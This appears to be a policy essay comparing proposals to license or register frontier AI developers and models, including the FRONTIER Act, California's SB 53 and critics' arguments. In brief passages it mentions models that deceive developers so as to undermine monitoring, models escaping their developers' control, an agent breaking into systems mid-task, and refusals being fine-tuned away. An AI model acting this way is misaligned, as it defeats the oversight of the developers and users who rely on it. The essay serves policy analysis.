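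S. 5616 judges dangerous abilities by comparison instead of against an absolute standard. The test measures how much a model raises the risk of a person creating a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without a frontier model. Officials then decide whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient. They would still have to choose how much added risk to accept, but they would at least have something to measure. The comparison is little use for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because that danger does not come from a person who wants help. S. 5616 avoids this difficulty by barring officials from requiring evaluations for any risk outside those five categories.

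A government could also begin testing before it settles on permanent standards. Blumenthal and Hawley took this approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, two years after their framework. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program to give Congress data on which it could base later regulation. But as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could not sell a system commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria, so the department would need at least a provisional standard from the beginning.

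MONITOR would leave the testing to independent organizations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had described monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising ideas for regulation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should license private verifiers because the tests do not exist yet. Private firms might well invent them faster than an agency would. The government would still have to judge whether a new test was any good, which takes much of the same expertise as inventing one.

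People who fear the worst can answer that if nobody can show a model is safe, nobody should release it. ControlAI would forbid any system without a robust safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. This is consistent with putting the burden of proof on the developer. But if no applicant can earn a license, the requirement is a ban, and anyone arguing for a ban has to justify giving up everything useful the models would have done.

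### Can a review keep up with the models?

Under S. 5616, a first review could last 90 days, and officials would have five more to announce the result. A second review could take another 95 days, and an appeal another 90. The whole process would take 280 days, or about nine months, if officials used all their time and the company caused no delay. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves in about that time, so a rival could by then match the model under review with half the compute.

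If every new version needs approval, delay also affects safety, because a version that corrects a dangerous fault has to wait like the others. ControlAI would automatically approve applications similar to ones already licensed, provided the model's capabilities had not significantly improved. That would let most corrections through quickly. But someone would still have to decide whether an improvement is significant, and a developer could split a large improvement into a series of small ones.

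SAFE's evaluators would work inside the company and could begin before the model was finished, leaving less to review at the end. This is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, but it needs evaluators who know the technology well and stay independent of the company.

Lawmakers can also set a deadline after which the developer may release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology examined such a plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too small to assess models systematically. S. 5616 would have authorized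 $50 million for its new office.

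## The case for regulating the company instead of the model

An office that reviews every frontier model has to keep up with releases that may come only weeks apart. The companies that develop the models are few and change more slowly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such firms in the United States. It argues that the law should place its duties on these firms, and that whether the duties apply should depend on a feature of the firm, such as its research spending. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science policy office.

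Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company. American law approves drugs one at a time, which works because drug development takes years and a pill already on the shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. One failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators largely supervise the bank itself. Similarly, hundreds of millions of people may depend on a frontier developer's model, attackers keep finding new ways to trick it, and the developer must continually monitor and correct it.

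Legislators could instead regulate how people use AI. Texas considered such a bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. Companies would have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system with a material effect on a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. A social media site's algorithm helps decide who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job there. Rules on use are also a poor defense against a model that learned during training to deceive people, because its users would have little chance of noticing.

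### What rules about models miss

A rule about models has to define what counts as a new one. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine several in one system and rewrite the software around them. If every small change counted as a new model, companies would be filing constantly, but a definition that ignored small changes could miss the one that made a system dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

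Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the internal body responsible for preventing such sabotage.

Other dangers come from combinations of models. In one of the paper's examples, a developer's best model is a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. Neither might seem very dangerous when tested separately, but the two could be dangerous together. Similarly, if a developer uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff and other software working with it.

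The contrast is slightly overstated, because rules about models can address some of these problems. The SAFE draft covers internal use, and a license for a single model can require the developer to protect the weights. But a law about models would not naturally cover the theft of a training method or the abolition of a safety committee.

Deciding to regulate the company leaves open how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the licenses and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, but they don't choose among them. Someone who wants a developer license and someone who opposes all licensing could both accept their argument about whom to regulate.

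### Spending as the threshold

The paper's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose to count only spending on compute. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. A spending threshold would probably need revision less often than a compute threshold, because compute has become a less reliable indicator of what models can do. Legislators without a technical background can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

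Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combining the two approaches. The law would apply to a company once it trained a single model that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or cost at least $100 million in compute, but the duties would cover the company's risky activities in general. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. Several states have already chosen something close to it.

### State laws with two tests

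California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

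New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups with the other two as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory can have billions of dollars from investors and no revenue because it has nothing on the market. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

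### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It measured developers' size by revenue alone. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill developed from the draft (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as referred to House committees.

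The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the source of the figures here, has three tiers. To enter a higher tier, the company and its affiliates must pass both financial tests, measured over the preceding 36 months. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
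|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None required | None required | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

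The large tier requires average annual revenue of only about $17 million, so for most companies spending would determine whether they fall into it. The bill counts spending regardless of how the company records it in its accounts.

Under the bill, a large developer would need a current federal registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The company would file a statement and pay a fee, so this is registration, not licensing. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more. The government would publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the bill does not clearly require it to publish the owners' names. Failure to register would cost $10,000 a day.

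Developers in all three tiers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. An incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model both count. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception undermines monitoring outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

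Even this company-based bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an individual model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The order could take effect provisionally for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

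A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes this office only in a single line of its definitions. That is a weak legal basis for an agency with several sets of regulations due within 180 days. The advocacy group ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. Trahan's office confirms that the bill is meant to override the California, New York and Illinois laws, though states could still regulate how businesses use AI.

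### Licensing the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act requires inspectors, rather than developers, to have a license. "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a similar system. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Governments would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licenses.

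Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant to become a verifier submits its tests and methods to the Under Secretary, who must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A very large developer then hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

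Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would make and enforce rules, while the FRONTIER verifiers mostly advise. The bill itself does not oblige a developer to follow their recommendations, though the Under Secretary's regulations could require it. The verifiers also apply an unusually broad standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private inspector would have to weigh, for instance, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, a judgment many people would want an elected government to make.

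A company that chooses its own inspector may choose a lenient one. If Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of frontier firms is right, a verifier would have at most ten possible American clients, and losing even one would hurt its business. The bill's main remedy is to require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved fall below the standard, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer ignored adequate advice. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Keeping verifiers honest would therefore depend on the Under Secretary noticing their mistakes.

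The requirement to hire a verifier takes effect one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take a client. It takes effect later for companies that first become covered after that date. If no verifier qualifies for a license, the requirement never takes effect.

### Two companies under four tests

Suppose a small laboratory earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI. After three years it has trained a very capable model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A retailer earns $40 billion a year and spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI, but its best model used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and is mediocre.

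| Test | Small laboratory | Rich retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Any model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year | Not covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large developer | Not covered |

If the aim is to find dangerous models, the sample spending test misclassifies both the retailer and the laboratory. Its defenders could reply that a retailer spending $2 billion a year may soon reach the frontier, and that officials should know about it beforehand. Their answer for the laboratory, that legislators could lower the figure to $300 million, is weaker because the law would then also cover companies that spend as much and achieve less.

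The FRONTIER Act handles this pair best, but it would fail if the facts changed slightly. If the laboratory sold nothing, it would fall into the lowest tier and would not have to register, however much it spent. If better methods let it train an equally capable model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, none of the four tests would cover it.

### Small entrants, restructured companies and adapted models

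Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules could miss dangerous models from smaller firms. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risk. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They would put money into making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models.

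The FRONTIER Act makes this problem harder to correct because the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but can only raise them. Only Congress could lower the compute threshold to include capable models trained more efficiently.

A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below a spending threshold. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Under banking law they consider whether companies are under common control, and under labor law they can treat several businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

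California's law and the FRONTIER Act both add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which California's definition includes. Congress could easily correct the wording. A rich company that pays for an independent laboratory's computing without controlling it would be harder to deal with, because the two would not be affiliates under either definition.

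Many firms build on models that others have trained, and the FRONTIER Act can be read in two ways when they do. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that. The bill counts compute from the original training run as well as from later modifications, so the start-up could be said to have trained a frontier model. That reading would impose reporting duties on large numbers of small firms. But the bill also defines a frontier developer as one that trained such a model using the required compute, and the start-up used far less. On that reading, a firm that fine-tuned away a model's refusals would have no duties under the bill.

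## The case against licensing

Many critics of licensing agree that AI could do serious harm, but they object to making work on AI unlawful until officials permit it, whether the law covers companies or individual models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published an early case against licensing in June 2023, the month after Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. To catch them, governments would have to watch data centers for large training runs, and the surveillance would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a model like Falcon, one of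 the most capable open models of 2023, would cost less than $1 million to train.

Some critics of licensing concluded that it would buy a few years at most. By May 2026, they thought publicly available models were only months behind the frontier, as they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK AI Security Institute has estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

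The 2023 essay also argues that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce licensing. Both could be partly true if law-abiding companies stayed out of the market while others ignored the rule. But a license gives its holder less market power the easier it is to get a capable model without one.

### Policing harmful uses

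Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. Critics of licensing would therefore enforce the existing laws against them, and add rules for particular uses of AI where the law has gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor regulating companies, say the attraction of this approach is that it leaves developers free to experiment.

Rules on uses also give officials something definite to test. Guha and colleagues point out that a crash test imitates the collisions cars actually have. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what customers will do with it, so it is hard to set a standard before release. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, but these have narrow uses. Carpenter and Ezell find in *An FDA for AI* that drug-style approval, copied unchanged, would suit frontier models badly because the product is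 hard to define and the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to.

Licensing models could also address the wrong part of the problem. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students with no scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia. They suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good, because they work no matter where a person got the information.

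The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quotes OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner opposes long-term restrictions on access but considers the danger real. The argument for controlling laboratories and materials still holds, because even a novice with excellent instructions needs both.

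Laws on use have weaknesses that better enforcement would not remove. Police may be unable to find someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because there is no account to trace. There may be no guilty user, for example if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems while doing an innocent task. Even when police can find the users, there may be too many. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to investigate each one, while the developer, who could perhaps have prevented them all, might have no duty to do anything.

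Some early critics thought a license for the most powerful models would cover too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called Altman's proposal insufficient, especially if it applied only above a certain scale of capability. A less capable model that wrongly denies people loans would need no license under such a rule.

### Would licensing protect established companies?

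Regulatory capture is economists' term for an industry bending its regulator's rules to its own advantage. It need not involve corruption. Ball explains that in a complex technical field the companies know more than the regulator, so officials find it hard not to defer to them. Kapoor and Narayanan thought in 2023 that AI companies' lobbying for licenses was itself an attempt at capture. If it succeeded, the companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who lacked the expertise to judge AI's risks.

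Some evidence counts against this suspicion. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it days after publication, once people had noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. The letter concerned open weights rather than licensing in general, and Nvidia benefits from open-weight models because it sells chips to companies that run them. Still, two of the three leading developers publicly opposed a restriction that would have hurt some of their rivals.

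Ball worries more about lobbying by other industries. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator of all general-purpose models would give them one place to lobby for limits on a competing technology. For instance, they might ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work, an idea Ball finds in a Nevada bill. A legislature can face the same pressure, but Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a technical agency.

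Even an honest regulator might protect large companies, because a small developer has less money to spend on an application. If each application cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million model but double the cost of a $5 million one.

Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt almost every company, and that the few it covered would already dominate the market, mainly because training a leading model costs so much. On these figures, their reply is sound for the first year or so. But Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of any given AI capability falls about tenfold within roughly a year. At that rate, developers could match the $500 million model for $5 million after two years. On the slower estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite, the computing would still cost $60–80 million by then.

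Regulators who wanted to keep requiring a license for anything as capable as the original model would then have to include many small developers, for whom the application might cost as much as the training. If regulators kept the threshold at $500 million, small developers could release equally capable models without permission. A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid burdening small companies and would suit a government mainly worried about what the newest models can do, but it would not keep a known dangerous capability under control for long.

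A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses only from generative AI platforms that already had large sales and many users, so it could hardly have kept out newcomers. However, Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can release an important new system without first being dominant.

### Evidence from the professions and medicine

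Governments have licensed occupations for long enough that researchers can study the effects. Guha and colleagues summarize a 2015 White House report that found licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations and lowered the wages of unlicensed workers relative to licensed workers with similar education and experience. Other studies have reached different conclusions about both effects.

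The evidence on quality is more favorable to licensing, at least when an occupation is first licensed. Law and Kim's 2005 history of occupational licensing and a 2016 study of early midwifery laws by Anderson and colleagues found that service improved when governments began to license previously unregulated health care occupations. Other work, including Barrios's 2018 study of a stricter education rule for accountants, suggests that returns diminish as requirements increase. A first license for frontier AI resembles the midwifery laws more than the accounting rule, which favors licensing. But a license improves quality only if examiners know what to look for, and there is no agreed safety standard for frontier models.

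One concern about licensing is regulatory capture. McMichael's 2017 study linked lobbying spending by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state would license health care occupations. This suggests that established practitioners often want licensing, though the laws may still have benefited patients.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) studied 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, and estimated that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion. Opponents of an FDA for AI can use the figure to show how expensive it is to enter an industry that needs approval. However, it doesn't measure how much the approval requirement adds, because it covers a company's whole investment in research and development, much of which would be necessary without any regulator.

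Rathi and colleagues (2023) studied novel high-risk medical devices that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2018 and found that meaningful competition came only from established manufacturers. This is closer to the critics' claim. But all the devices needed approval, so it is hard to tell the effect of that requirement from the general difficulty of developing and selling such devices.

The FDA's experience also shows the risk of speeding up reviews. Its median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. An AI regulator would be under much greater pressure to do the same, since even ten months is longer than the best open models are estimated to lag behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

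On the whole, these studies support the claim that licensing restricts entry, but they do not show how large the effect would be in frontier AI. Licensing the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan count would exclude far fewer competitors than a license that keeps many people from working as hairdressers, unless the threshold fell. The occupational evidence would apply more directly to some organizations' proposals to license individual data scientists. Guha and colleagues cite one account that licensing in medicine and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at schools and unions, sharply reduced the number of Black practitioners.

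### Open research and independent testing

Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from people who build, study and modify open ones. Guha and colleagues warn that even registration could slow this work if it burdened researchers, and that licensing could make it harder for users to expose a model's faults. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point in 2023, citing computer security, where publishing a system's workings has generally made it safer than hiding them. They wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate the best models.

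Critics of licensing also feared the effects of everyone relying on the same few models. A single security flaw could expose thousands of apps at once. If all employers screened applicants with one model, a person it rejected could be shut out of every job.

Licensing could also threaten open-source AI. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published in June 2026 after a new executive order on reviewing AI models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu fear that future rules could ban open source "inadvertently or intentionally". They describe open source as a way of sharing and building technology that is safe and secure and helps the economy grow. A licensing law could ban open-weight models inadvertently if it required developers to monitor users or be able to shut the model down, because no open-weight model could meet either requirement.

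The comparison with ordinary open-source software works better for faults than for dangerous abilities. Anyone can find a bug in open code and publish a fix, and users benefit from installing it. But a published fix won't remove a model's knowledge of pathogens from copies whose owners want to keep that knowledge.

How much licensing would restrict independent research would depend on how the law was written. The law could exempt small experimental models, or require license holders to give outside testers access. Outsiders might then learn more about closed models than they do today, when the companies decide who gets access. They would still have less freedom than with open-weight models, which they can study without permission.

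### Power over speech and knowledge

People increasingly use AI models to find information and to write, so whoever controls the models has some control over what people read and write. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan worried mainly about control by developers. They warned that if licensing left only a few developers, those companies' decisions about what chatbots may discuss would help define acceptable speech, and the chatbots' apparent opinions could influence people on a massive scale.

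In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan focus more on the government. They argue that to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, officials would have to decide which models developers may release, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access through APIs. As other developers caught up, officials would need still more power. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

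Opponents of licensing cite two attempts to restrict technical knowledge in the United States. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

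The encryption case shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but it is a weaker guide to the danger from AI. Encryption mainly hides information, while people can also use a model that finds flaws in software to attack it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have sometimes gained lasting powers in response to a new technology, as when terrorist use of dynamite contributed to the growth of federal surveillance.

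Under one definition, a government intervention is extraordinary to the degree that it acts before any demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A license requirement passed by Congress would have the first two features but not the third. Congress could also limit licensing officials' discretion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

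### What critics would do instead

Besides incident reporting, Stanford HAI recommends outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials check companies' claims without a large new agency. Ball proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified company would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball prefers private bodies partly because Congress often gives agencies important jobs without the money to do them, as it has with the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export controls on AI chips.

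Ball's bargain would weaken another alternative to licensing, developer liability. A fraud victim who could otherwise sue a certified developer would have to rely on the certifier having set a good standard. A developer that didn't expect to lose in court would have little reason to join.

Kapoor and Narayanan put most weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central". They expect AI to transform society, its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and highly capable models to remain widely available. If such models do remain widely available, it would be unwise to rely mainly on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

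In cybersecurity, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outside experts who report flaws. Fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs, are a precedent. For years they have found far more flaws than humans could. Although anyone can download them, they are used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

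A new capability first appears in an expensive model that few people can use, then becomes cheap and common. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner would lengthen it with limited restrictions on access, such as delaying open releases, but thinks trying to hold a capability back forever would be ineffective and threaten freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. This narrows the disagreement with supporters of licensing, some of whom also want only a delay.

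The delay before open models catch up with closed ones is valuable only if people use it to prepare. If open models are four to seven months behind, a hospital has that long to replace vulnerable systems after a closed model gains a new cyber capability, unless it starts earlier. Toner admits that the delay might be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little about resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The critics doubt that the government could run one licensing office well, yet their own proposal needs competent work from far more officials. They answer that this work is spread out, so some of it can fail without making the rest useless. A well-defended power grid helps even if hospitals are slow to replace their systems, whereas licensing could fail everywhere at once if someone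 found a much cheaper way to train models.

Preparing for human attackers protects less against an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Toner applies the argument only to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident, and their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. Anyone who doubts that they can has a reason to want official checks before training or internal use, even if equally capable models would be freely available a few months later.

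## Can AI systems be identified like people, companies and vehicles?

Registration and licensing work only if officials, buyers and courts can tell which AI system they are dealing with. Supporters of these policies often cite existing schemes for identifying people, companies and vehicles. Those schemes serve different purposes, and no single scheme covers a model, the agents running on it and the people who use them.

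### What the older registers do

Civil registration began largely as an aid to tax collectors. Hadfield, drawing on the political scientist James Scott, describes how early states mapped plots of land and recorded who owed tax on each one, which required people to have fixed names. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE. European governments followed much later, and colonial powers then imposed surnames on the peoples they ruled. Courts came to rely on the same records. A plaintiff must ordinarily sue under a registered name, and a defendant's registered address often determines which court can hear the case.

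The first trading companies needed a charter from the crown, which was in effect a license. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let founders create a company by registering it instead. In the United States today, a company that registers in a state must name a representative who will accept legal papers at a stated address, so a plaintiff doesn't have to track down the shareholders. McKernon and colleagues point out that lawsuits and public enforcement actions begin with the delivery of those papers.

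In 1901 New York became the first American state to require car registration, and owners made their own plates showing their initials. Road law now has three separate parts, which proposals for AI often merge.

| Road law | What it covers | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| License plate and vehicle identification number (VIN) | One car and its owner | An ID for one running agent |
| Type approval, used in Europe | A design, and every car built to it | Approval of a model, and every copy of it |
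| Driver's license | A person's fitness to drive | A license for whoever puts an agent to work |

Hadfield cites the vehicle identification number (VIN) as a precedent for registering models. But a register of models is a list of designs, so it is more like the FDA's list of medical devices than a state's list of individual cars. The driver's license has almost no equivalent in the main AI proposals. The closest is ControlAI's application license, which would cover companies that build products on a licensed model but not the people who use those products.

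### When is it still the same model?

A vehicle identification number (VIN) belongs to one car for life. Two identical cars that leave the factory on the same day have different VINs, and each car keeps its VIN if it is repainted or gets a new engine.

The obvious equivalent for a model is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the weights file. Unlike an identifier for a person, company or vehicle, the fingerprint is the same for every copy of the file and changes completely if someone alters a single weight.

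Suppose a developer registers a model and publishes its weights, and four other people then use them.

| What happens | Fingerprint | Behavior | New entry in a model register? | New agent ID? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting company runs 10,000 copies | Same | Same | No | Yes, for each running agent |
| An engineer rounds the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper chip | Different | Nearly the same | No | Yes, for each running agent |
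| A hobbyist fine-tunes away the model's refusals | Different | Much more dangerous | Yes | Yes, for each running agent |
| A retailer writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Same | Possibly very different | No | Yes, with the new prompt on record |

The answers about the model register are based on the assumption that its purpose is to inform officials about dangerous abilities. A rule based on fingerprints would handle two of the four cases badly. It would require the engineer to file a new entry for a change that hardly matters, and it could not detect the retailer's change.

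The hobbyist's version is the hardest to deal with. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a test of dangerous abilities would decide whether it needed a full filing. Removing refusals adds no new abilities, so if the original developer tested the model with its refusals switched off, the two versions would score about the same and the hobbyist would only have to submit a name. If the developer tested it with refusals on, the new version would appear much more capable than the original.

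A fingerprint is still useful for checking that a company is running the same file an inspector tested. Customers who use the model through an API can't check this themselves, because the company keeps the weights.

Medical device identifiers are a better pattern for AI than car identifiers. In the United States, they have two parts. The first gives the manufacturer and version, and is the same on every unit of that version. The second gives details such as the batch or serial number. An AI identifier could likewise have one part for the model version and another for the particular agent.

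### Who answers for an agent?

Hadfield's argument for registering agents concerns courts more than regulators. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested testing agents by giving one $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To succeed, the agent might commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers and hire people, and a supplier it never paid would need someone to sue.

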